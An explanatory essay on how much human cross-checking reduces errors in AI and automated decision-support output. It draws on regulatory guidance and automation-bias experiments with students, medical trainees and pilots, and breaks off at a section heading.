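# How much human cross-checking reduces errors in AI decision-support text

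## What cross-checking is expected to do and how to measure it

Decision-support text is machine-generated text that a person uses to decide or act. Examples include a drug-interaction alert on a doctor's screen, a recommended treatment, a draft clinic letter and a cockpit message warning of an engine fire. A person usually makes the final decision and can cross-check the text before acting, which means comparing it with at least one other source, such as an instrument, a patient's chart, a reference book or their own knowledge. By the 1990s, aviation psychologists were measuring how well people do this. The question now applies to many more workplaces, because language models write notes, summaries and advice that someone is supposed to read before they take effect.

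There is a serious argument that the human check makes even a mediocre machine safe, because experts rarely depend on one source. A doctor who reads a wrong dose recommendation can also draw on the patient in the room, the blood results, the drug's label and years of prescribing experience, and a wrong dose ought to conflict with at least one of them. The doctor has the training to notice the conflict and the authority to override the machine (to dismiss its alert or recommendation), and is blamed if the patient is harmed. On this view, a machine's mistake leads to a wrong decision only when all these other safeguards fail too. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and the doctor independently misses one in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of decisions are wrong.

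That calculation depends on the sources being independent, and two sources can share the same error. Even with fully independent sources, it is optimistic, because the one-in-ten figure applies only if the doctor looks, sees the contradiction and acts on it.

### Who relies on the check

In the United States, whether a professional can check software's recommendations helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress set the rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, nonbinding interpretation. Software falls outside the device definition if it meets four conditions. It must not process medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use the kind of medical information that clinicians ordinarily discuss. It must support a health professional's judgement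 without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. They should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the program meets the other criteria. It would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24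 hours.

All of this concerns whether a clinician could check the recommendations. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but the FDA sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

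These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, a group that includes medical devices. The National Law Review reported that the first date was 2 August 2026 until an amending regulation came into force in July 2026. It is also unclear how much the awareness duty will achieve, because a regulator can check a manual for warnings much more easily than it can check whether users are aware of the risk while they work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context, which also cause over-reliance, and that the duty will be hard to enforce.

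Official reliance on human checking is clearest in guidance on ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a medical consultation and write the summary or letter. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which was new in April 2026 according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), makes the clinician accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. Clinicians must check the notes every time, within "a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". Once a clinician has signed off a summary, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion makes sense for privacy, but it removes the best source for checking the note, so a colleague who later doubts a sentence can rely only on the memories of the people who were in the room.

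NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to approve every output before anything further happens. It also calls for the organisations buying these tools to keep auditing clinical documentation. The Health Professional Councils Authority, an Australian state body, likewise says in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* that there is "no safe point" at which a clinician can let the tool write a record without review.

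Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, read 74 official English-language documents that bear on these tools, thirteen of which address them directly. In those thirteen, the clinician's check is the central safeguard. The "drafting fiction" is the convention that machine-written text remains a draft until a clinician signs it, whatever the signing involved. The errors a clinician has to find vary widely. Australia's safety commission warns of invented diagnoses and of "medication" turning into "mediation", and a Welsh health board warns of "does" turning into "does not". Testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product they tried, and found that a supplier's accuracy drifted as its algorithms changed. Atiku found much less in the documents about how to check or how long checking should take. Ontario's privacy regulator goes further than most by asking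 for software that flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure until somebody has verified it. Such software can make a clinician confirm that they have checked the text, but it can't make them read it.

Atiku coded the documents alone and did not test whether any scribe is safe in use, so the study is evidence of what officials expect rather than what clinicians do. The officials expect a reader to catch the errors, but hardly anyone has quantified this.

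### Omission, commission and the missing baseline

People who rely on a machine to flag problems can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no warning appeared. A commission error is following wrong machine advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, even though the gauges in plain view show normal readings.

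Automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing other information, is thought to lead to both. An observer can often record this substitution by noting whether the user opened the other source. The FDA defines automation bias more loosely, as a propensity to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which is harder to measure because someone first has to decide how much reliance would have been right. Most of the time the bias does no visible harm, because a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread will look competent as long as the recommendations are good.

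A commission error can also have more than one cause. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several experiments, Skitka asked whether people who follow wrong advice never look at the other instruments, or look at them and trust the machine anyway. Putting the gauge next to the alert may help someone who never looked, but will do little for someone who saw the gauge and discounted it.

Attributing either kind of error to the machine requires an unaided baseline, meaning how well the same kind of people do the same task without it, because people miss things anyway. For example, if doctors with a silent alert system overlook 30% of dangerous prescriptions, that is not evidence of complacency if doctors with no alert system overlook 40%.

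### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

Suppose a share *w* of a machine's outputs is wrong. Silence has to count as an output here, so an alarm that should have sounded and did not is a wrong one. For a person to stop a wrong output, three things must happen in order. The user has to check it, with probability *v*. The check has to expose the error, with probability *d*, because a doctor can open the right page of the chart and still not see the contradiction. Then the user has to act on the discovery, with probability *a*, instead of concluding that the machine probably knows better. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the user corrects or rejects before they take effect, is the product:

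catch rate = *v* × *d* × *a*

Checking has a cost too. Users sometimes reject outputs that were right, and *f* is the share of right outputs they lose this way. The residual error, the share of decisions still wrong after the human check, is therefore:

residual error = *w*(1 − *vda*) + (1 − *w*)*f*

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, with *v* = 0.65, *d* = 0.55, *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 1%. Of the 500 wrong outputs in 10,000, users check 325, see the error in about 179, and act on about 161. The catch rate is therefore only 32%, even though each step succeeds more than half the time. The other 339 errors go uncorrected, and users wrongly reject 95 of the 9,500 right outputs. That leaves 434 wrong decisions, or about 4.3%, compared with 5% without checking.

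Improving some steps of cross-checking would reduce errors much more than improving others. With these numbers, the residual error would fall only to 4.2% if users always acted on the errors they found. It would fall to 3.5% if they checked every wrong output, and to 3.0% if every check exposed the error. Telling users to challenge the AI more does little when they usually haven't noticed the error.

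The last term of the formula matters more as machines get better. If the same users check a machine that errs in only 2% of cases, 2.3% of decisions end up wrong, because the users change more right outputs to wrong ones than they correct. The two effects balance at a machine error rate of about 3%, where *w* equals *f* ÷ (*f* + *vda*). *f* might fall as users learn to trust the better machine, but then *v* might fall as well.

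The formula can mislead in two ways. First, it counts every caught error as a right decision, but a doctor who rejects a wrong drug may choose another wrong one. If that happened one time in five, the residual error in the first example would be 4.7%. Second, multiplying the three probabilities is exact only if each one describes the cases that passed the previous step, and researchers who take *v* from one experiment and *d* from another cannot be sure of that. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, and users check 90% of these and find the error in 90% of their checks. For the other, subtle half, the figures are 40% and 20%. The averages are again 0.65 and 0.55, but the true catch rate is 40%, not 32%, because users do most of their checking where checks work best. Experiments on prescribing can avoid this second problem by recording in the same session who opened a second source and who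 then found the error.

### Eighty students with and without an aid

Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment that is still a good model for making the comparison. Eighty undergraduates flew a computer simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. At the same time, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge drifted into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each.

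Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Cross-checking was very easy because the gauges and the map were on the same screen as the aid.

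Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The unaided baseline rules out the explanation that the events were simply hard to notice. In the discussion of the results, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy, and the mean is the safer figure to use.

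The six wrong directives did more damage. Aided students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that the instruments contradicting the directives were perfectly reliable. About a quarter of the group followed all six, and one student followed none. Blind faith in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 82% both for announcing events and for its directives, when the actual figure was 94% for each.

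And yet the aided students did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The table shows how people can catch few of an aid's failures and still benefit from it overall. The aided students caught fewer than half of the failures, and on those twelve events they gave about six fewer correct responses than people working without the aid. But unaided people, who were busy with a joystick, also missed many ordinary events, and the aid's prompts led to about eleven more correct responses on those, for a net gain of about five. Counting only the errors the aid induced would make it seem harmful, but the total alone would not show that students followed a wrong directive about two times in three.

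A student who did exactly what the aid displayed would have scored 88, and the aided students scored 88.67. In the formula, *w* was 12% and the catch rate was 47%. Students also got 5.6% of the events wrong when the aid was right, some of them perhaps through slips rather than deliberate rejection. This gives a residual error of 11.3%, against 12% for the aid alone. So the aid helped the students quite a lot, even though their checking barely improved on its output. These are separate findings, but studies of human oversight often report one as though it settled the other.

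The students were not pilots, and an aid that fails twelve times in little more than an hour is less reliable than most aids used in cockpits or hospitals, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to professionals. Professionals can still be tested with the same design, which compares performance on the same events with and without the aid and counts all the events in the score.

### How reliable an aid has to be

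The same data give a rough answer to a practical question. How often must an aid be right before people do better with it than without it? If the aid is right with probability *r*, the accuracy of its users is *r* times their accuracy when it is right, plus (1 − *r*) times their accuracy when it is wrong. Setting that equal to the unaided accuracy and solving for *r* gives the break-even reliability:

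break-even reliability = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when the aid is wrong) ÷ (accuracy when the aid is right − accuracy when the aid is wrong)

Aided students were correct on 94.4% of events when the aid was right (83.03 of 88) and on 47% when it was wrong (5.64 of 12). Unaided accuracy was 83.7%. At these rates, an aid that was right on fewer than about 77% of events would have made these students less accurate than no aid. Their aid was right on 88%, well above that threshold.

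The figure is less certain than it looks because unaided students did far better on the twelve events where the aid failed (98.6%) than on the other 88 (81.6%), even though nothing distinguished the two groups of events for them. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted any button press on the six unannounced events as noticing, even if it was the wrong button. If the baseline does differ between the two groups in this way, the break-even point rises to about 80%.

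The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In this experiment, the net gain disappears if a mistake on one of the twelve failure events is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on any other event. The difference doesn't matter for a missed waypoint in a simulation. In a hospital, the ratio could easily be higher than 1.8, for instance if the machine's rare errors are the dangerous ones, but it could also be lower.

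The assumption most open to doubt is that the two accuracies stay fixed as reliability changes. In Skitka's data, students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often made fewer errors of both kinds, so a visibly bad aid might provoke more checking and do less harm than the formula predicts. A very good aid might lead its users to check less, but this would lower their overall score only slightly. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, these students would score about 92% if they still caught 47% of its failures, and about 90% if they caught only 10%. Both scores are better than the students would get working alone, but the lower one is well below the 95% that the aid would score without them.

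## How often experts check, and how often checking finds the error

People may catch 47% of a machine's failures or only 10%, depending on whether they open another source and, if they do, whether they find the error. Many experiments record only the final decision, so their results don't show which step failed. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, logged both steps for the same people on the same prescriptions.

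### A drug reference one click away

The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. They used a simulated prescribing system, and in each scenario they received a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to spot it and prescribe only the rest.

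Every student worked under three conditions. In some scenarios the alert system was off, and the students knew it. In others it correctly flagged only the dangerous drug. In the rest it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one, giving students one opportunity for an omission error and one for a commission error.

The students could open the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard reference for Australian clinicians, with one click at any time. A pharmacist had confirmed that its entries contained enough information to expose the errors. The experimenters told the students that alerts could be wrong, showed them how to look up a drug, and instructed them to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. Apart from the students' inexperience, conditions for cross-checking were nearly ideal.

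The table combines error rates from the team's first report on the experiment with results from the later analysis of checking. It leaves out some scenarios in which the experimenters deliberately interrupted students.

| | Alerts off | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 8% | 7% | 67% |
| Share of task time spent in the reference | 34% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

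Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors that students made without alerts, but students did worse with incorrect alerts than with none. By the break-even formula, an alert system with these effects would reduce omission errors overall if it flagged more than about 44% of dangerous prescriptions. This estimate ignores the patients who miss out on safe drugs because of false alerts.

Students opened the reference at least once in 64.7% of scenarios. Thirty-four of them used it every time and eleven never did. But these figures include lookups of any drug, and the catch rate depends on whether students looked up the dangerous one. When alerts were incorrect, students avoided the omission error in 23% of scenarios, and those who had opened the right entry avoided it 54% of the time. Even if every success came from someone who had opened that entry, at most about 42% of students opened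 it. The 0.65 assumed for *v* in the earlier worked example was therefore too high.

Among students who opened the right drug entry, 46% still prescribed the dangerous drug when they were shown incorrect alerts, and 35% did when alerts were off. Students missed the problem even without alerts, perhaps because they had to match a line in the entry to a detail in the patient's history.

The difference between 35% and 46% would, on its own, have reduced the share of dangerous drugs caught by about a sixth. The share actually fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%, so most of the loss came from students who never opened the right entry.

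The alerts also seem to have influenced which drugs students looked up. With correct alerts, students opened the entry for the dangerous drug about as often as they did with alerts off, even though they spent a much smaller share of their time in the reference. They most likely looked up the flagged drug and skipped many of the others. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, that drug was among those they skipped.

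Students who avoided omission errors also spent slightly more of their time reading the reference, 28.4% compared with 24.7% for those who made them. That is a difference of about six seconds in a typical three-drug scenario, which took 2 minutes 45 seconds. Judging by typical task times, students spent roughly 18 seconds reading about each drug on lists of three and roughly 8 seconds on lists of eight. Yet they missed the dangerous drug about as often on short lists as on long ones, so reading time can't explain all the misses.

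Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors, but their experiment gives stronger evidence that alerts reduce checking, because every student worked both with and without alerts. Students chose whether to open an entry, so the more careful or knowledgeable ones may have been more likely both to open it and to understand it.

Of the students who opened the entry that refuted the false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe drug, even though they had been told to believe the entry.

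### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Skitka's flight simulation could not show whether students who followed wrong advice had failed to check the instruments or had checked and discounted them. She therefore ran three further studies in which students were given all the information. They read that a computer and some gauges disagreed, were told how reliable each was, and chose which to follow. If people discount other sources in favour of computers, the students should still have preferred the computer.

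In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft and hearing a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the two sources and in whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, regardless of the distance to the airport.

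Individual students' averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, but this may only reflect how they broke ties. The two sources were equally reliable in a third of the choices, so a student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would score +0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges. Skitka instead took the clusters as a sign that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges.

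The other two studies also found no overall preference for the computer. In one, 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and the average score was −0.01. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant, and the average score was 0.04.

Participants in these two studies did show a different bias, towards acting. In the nuclear study, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, and the bias towards acting was stronger when failing to act could release radiation. Drivers were inclined to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, even when the advice to stop came from the less reliable source, but not in a dangerous one. In the flight simulation, the aid always recommended an action and the gauges usually indicated that none was needed, so some of the students who seemed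 to be obeying the aid may just have preferred to act.

Skitka concluded that people commit these errors mainly because they don't look. Her studies are decent evidence that people don't generally discount contradictory information, at least among students who have time to think and know how reliable each source is. They are weaker evidence that people in the simulator failed to look. Because the descriptions spelled out the contradiction, the studies could not detect people who look at the right gauge but don't take in what it shows.

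Nearly half of the students who opened the relevant entry still followed a false alert, so a failure to look does not fully explain the prescribing results. A preference for action doesn't explain them well either, because following the alert meant leaving a drug out. Students may have felt that leaving it out was the cautious choice.

### Looking without noticing

Experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system tracked more closely what people looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 56 engineering students four and a half hours of practice before testing them. When the system broke down, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. An automated aid proposed a diagnosis to 42 of them, and the other 14 worked without it. Each tank level, flow rate or history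 graph was hidden until a student clicked on it and then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the log recorded everything they opened.

The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. While the aid was working properly, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but kept opening the necessary ones. They diagnosed nearly 100% of these faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working without the aid.

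After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the fault correctly. Seven of those who accepted it had skipped at least one of the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but the other 11 had opened them all.

In the log, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something looked odd, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had not differed in this way while the aid was right. But a steady pace could mean either that students did not notice the contradiction or that they noticed it and thought little of it.

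In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a final, wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. (This appears to be the second experiment in the 2012 article, so it does not separately confirm that article's results.) Eleven of the 88 students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

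These results suggest that people often look at the right information without noticing what it means, and seldom knowingly discount it. But they come from five people, whose memories may have been inaccurate. A student who saw the low flow and dismissed it might have remembered it as normal a minute later, as some pilots have remembered confirming signs that never appeared. Still, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings, so the questions probably measured a real difference between the two groups.

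Those 77 students also show that people can be good at catching a machine's errors. Their catch rate was 88%, compared with 57% in the first life-support experiment and between a quarter and a third in the prescribing experiment. The difference may be partly due to how well people could do the task alone, since they are unlikely to catch a machine's error if they would have missed the same problem without it. Nearly all the unaided engineering students diagnosed the critical fault correctly, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a skills test. The medical students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs with alerts off.

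A person may also check one kind of output carefully and another kind hardly at all. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people work with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms during training later made fewer omission errors, which are failures to notice a fault when the aid raises no alarm, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of the participants in that study followed a wrong diagnosis.

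### What users of language models say they check

The available figures on how often people verify text written by language models are mostly self-reported. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of the 56 used ChatGPT, and their most common task was writing referral or discharge letters.

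These regular users said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, whereas NHS England expects users of AI scribes to check every output. Thirty-six of the 56 had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected.

Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less (a rank correlation of −0.31). Users who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Seeing an error may make people check more, but people who check more also find more errors, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

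It is also unclear what "verified line by line" meant in practice. A doctor can read every line of a discharge letter for sense without comparing it with the patient's chart. That would catch a garbled sentence, but probably not a missing allergy, because the letter can make sense without mentioning it. Under the definition used here, reading for sense counts as cross-checking only if the doctor compares the text with something, such as their own knowledge of the patient.

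An expert who checks 70% of outputs may not check 70% of the wrong ones, because that depends on which outputs she skips. Suppose a doctor drafts 100 letters with AI, five of them contain a serious error, and she checks 70. If she skips 30 more or less at random, she will miss 1.5 of the wrong letters on average. If she skips simple letters that rarely go wrong, she might miss only 0.5. But if she skips the letters that sound most convincing, her selection may not help at all, because these tools write fluently whether or not they are correct, as Stoiacovici and colleagues note. Their survey does not show how clinicians chose which outputs to check, and they say it cannot distinguish careful selection from complacency.

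People can also choose which output to check based on what is at stake. That may reduce harm even if it catches no more errors, since the errors they miss will matter less. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about plausible but false output from language models. About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One person trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. These answers show that some people intend to check selectively, but not that they actually do.

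Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger, less encouraging surveys. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees rely on language models' output without checking its accuracy, and the consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. These are percentages of people, while the Romanian figure is a percentage of outputs, so they do not necessarily conflict. Someone who checks nine outputs in ten might truthfully say they sometimes rely on unchecked text.

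Behavioural records would avoid some of these problems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI advisors that organisations offer to the public or their staff, such as customer-service chatbots and medical assistants. It distinguishes being sceptical of an answer from trying to verify it, and trying from succeeding, which is close to the distinction between *v* and *d*. Only six of the 18 studies it tabulates examine verification, though almost all measure whether users relied on the answer, so researchers often have to infer from the final decision whether anybody checked. The review gives no overall verification rate.

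They suggest that records of behaviour, including whether users consult sources, would be more direct evidence. When a tool cites documents, its logs could show how often professionals open them. This rate would not depend on anyone's memory, but it would be a poor measure of how often professionals catch errors. A lawyer who knows the cited case well could see that the summary is wrong without opening the case, while another could open it and overlook the relevant paragraph. In the prescribing experiment, nearly half of the people who opened the right page of the reference made the error anyway.

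### Why people check reliable machines less

As an AI system improves, each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches half of all errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, users catch an average of one error every 20 checks, which take ten minutes. If 1% are wrong, catching one error takes an average of 200 checks, or an hour and 40 minutes. A doctor with patients waiting has good reason to check less often, and may be right to do so if the errors are minor.

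Experience may also lead people to check less. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which correct outputs increase trust, and people who trust the machine put less effort into checking. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens when they check less, and the habit grows stronger.

The data support only part of this account. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly over two hours. Students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were also no more likely to accept the final, wrong one than students who had received five. Having already seen the aid fail mattered more. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

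Better AI systems may lead to less checking partly because fewer users see errors. The chance that a user's first 20 outputs contain no errors is about 12% if 10% of outputs are wrong, and about 82% if 1% are wrong. The share of users who notice no errors will be higher than these figures, because people miss some of the errors they receive.

Rare errors are also harder to detect for people who do check. Suppose a reader notices a slight oddity that appears nine times as often in wrong outputs as in right ones. If 10% of outputs are wrong, this one has a 50% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 8%, and the reader could reasonably dismiss the oddity. People who expect to find nothing may also stop looking sooner. Psychologists who study visual search call the result the prevalence effect, meaning that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

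The prescribing and life-support experiments did not vary how often the machine was wrong in a way that would measure whether rare errors are harder to find. But the students who went through contradictory readings at their usual pace, after 18 correct diagnoses, behaved consistently with this effect. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios with alerts switched on. If rare errors are harder to find, people using a much more reliable system might do worse than the medical students, 54% of whom avoided the omission error after opening the right entry.

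Wrong decisions can still become rarer when users check less, if the machine also makes fewer errors. Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its users' catch rate falls from 60% to 30% because they check less and notice less. Before the improvement, 1,000 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong and users catch 600, leaving a residual error of 4%. Afterwards, 100 are wrong and users catch 30, leaving a residual error of 0.7%. Wrong decisions therefore fall by a factor of a little under six. If users had kept catching 60% of errors, the residual error would have fallen by a factor of ten, to 0.4%.

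The example leaves out correct outputs that users wrongly reject. If users of the better machine rejected even 0.5% of its correct outputs, they would introduce about 50 errors, more than the 30 they catch.

Leaving those rejections aside, a drop in checking can cancel out the machine's improvement only if the new machine's error rate is still above 4%, the old residual error. For instance, if the error rate fell only to 5% and the catch rate dropped to 10%, 4.5% of decisions would be wrong, slightly more than with the old machine. If the error rate fell to 1%, fewer decisions would be wrong than before, even if nobody checked.

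## Pilots whose instruments contradicted the automation

Airline pilots ought to do better than the students used in most of the experiments that recorded what people looked at. Pilots have thousands of hours of practice, most of the instruments they need are in front of them, and their procedures include comparing readings. If expert cross-checking reliably stops a machine's errors anywhere, it should do so in a cockpit.

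Comparing instruments is also often the only check a pilot has. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka's collaborator on the student experiment, makes this point in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), a review of how cockpits have changed. Early airmail pilots could follow railway tracks, she writes, but a pilot in cloud has only the displays. The pilot therefore has to check whether the displays agree with each other and with what the aircraft should be doing. Because each display is so reliable, full agreement is strong evidence that all is well.

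Disagreement with the automation can be hard to see. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots had apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where "−33" on the panel meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. As Mosier notes, the cockpit looks very similar in the two modes. A pilot could therefore have looked at the setting and seen what he expected.

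Even a diligent pilot may also have no second source to check when an alert is the only sign of a problem. *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) catalogued what pilots of five airliner types would see, hear, feel or smell in 23 situations, including engine fires and hydraulic failures. It separated alerts, which manufacturers design to attract attention, from cues such as the smell of smoke or a needle in an unusual position. Some situations produce both, but others produce only an alert or only a cue, and a hidden cabin fire may produce neither at first.

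### The wrong engine and the fire that wasn't there

In the simulator studies, by contrast, pilots had access to the contradictory evidence. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave professional crews conflicting signs of engine trouble. Some crews had a traditional paper checklist, while others had an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's state and pointed them towards shutting down engine 1, although the gauges showed that engine 1 was recovering and engine 2 was more badly damaged. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper. Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

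Judging by the group using paper checklists, a quarter of the crews would probably have chosen the wrong engine without automation, and the automated checklist tripled that share. The size of the effect is much less certain, because simulator studies of whole crews tend to be small. With eight crews in each group, for example, six would have chosen wrongly with the automated checklist and two with the paper one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

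In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of about two dozen airline pilots who were used to highly automated aircraft. Each flew a simplified simulator alone, without the second pilot who would normally monitor the flight. Sometimes the automation failed to carry out a change correctly, such as a new altitude or heading, and did not alert the pilot. The displays showed the discrepancy, but pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

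No comparison group flew the same events without the automation, so that figure does not show how many of the misses the automation caused. Skitka later called the idea that automation reduces vigilance a "working assumption" of the team's research, and the experiment with eighty students was designed to test it. The students' results make it plausible that automation caused many of the pilots' omissions too.

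The same pilots received a false message announcing an engine fire. Aviation Today reported that the experimenters had reminded them before the flights of five other indicators that would show a real fire. None of these indicators confirmed the message, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

On a questionnaire after the trial, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but hadn't applied it when they shut down a healthy engine. This makes the shutdowns harder to explain as caution, which would justify acting on weak evidence if ignoring a real fire were much more dangerous.

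When they explained their decisions, 67% of the pilots recalled at least one confirming sign that had not been there. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and suggests that experience may contribute to it by leading pilots to see what they expect. The pilots may instead have seen no such sign at the time and filled in the memory afterwards, when they had to justify the shutdown. These explanations are hard to distinguish because the researchers asked only after the decision. Either way, a pilot's sincere statement that he cross-checked a warning is weak evidence that he did, and the same may be true of doctors' statements about how often they verify AI-written letters.

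On the other events, telling some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, verified it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and it may just mean that careful people feel more responsible.

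Pilots can also look at the right display and miss the problem, as some of the engineering students in the life-support experiments did. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) describes a study in which pilots failed to notice that the automation was in an inappropriate mode, even though they had frequently been looking at the mode display when the problem occurred. The researchers attributed the failures to poor knowledge of how the system worked, so telling pilots to look more often would probably have achieved little.

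Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on a simulator study in which 16 airline pilots were good at noticing that instruments had failed but poor at working out what was wrong, possibly because automation had left them out of practice. A pilot who notices a failure may therefore still make a wrong decision.

### Advice about routes and ice

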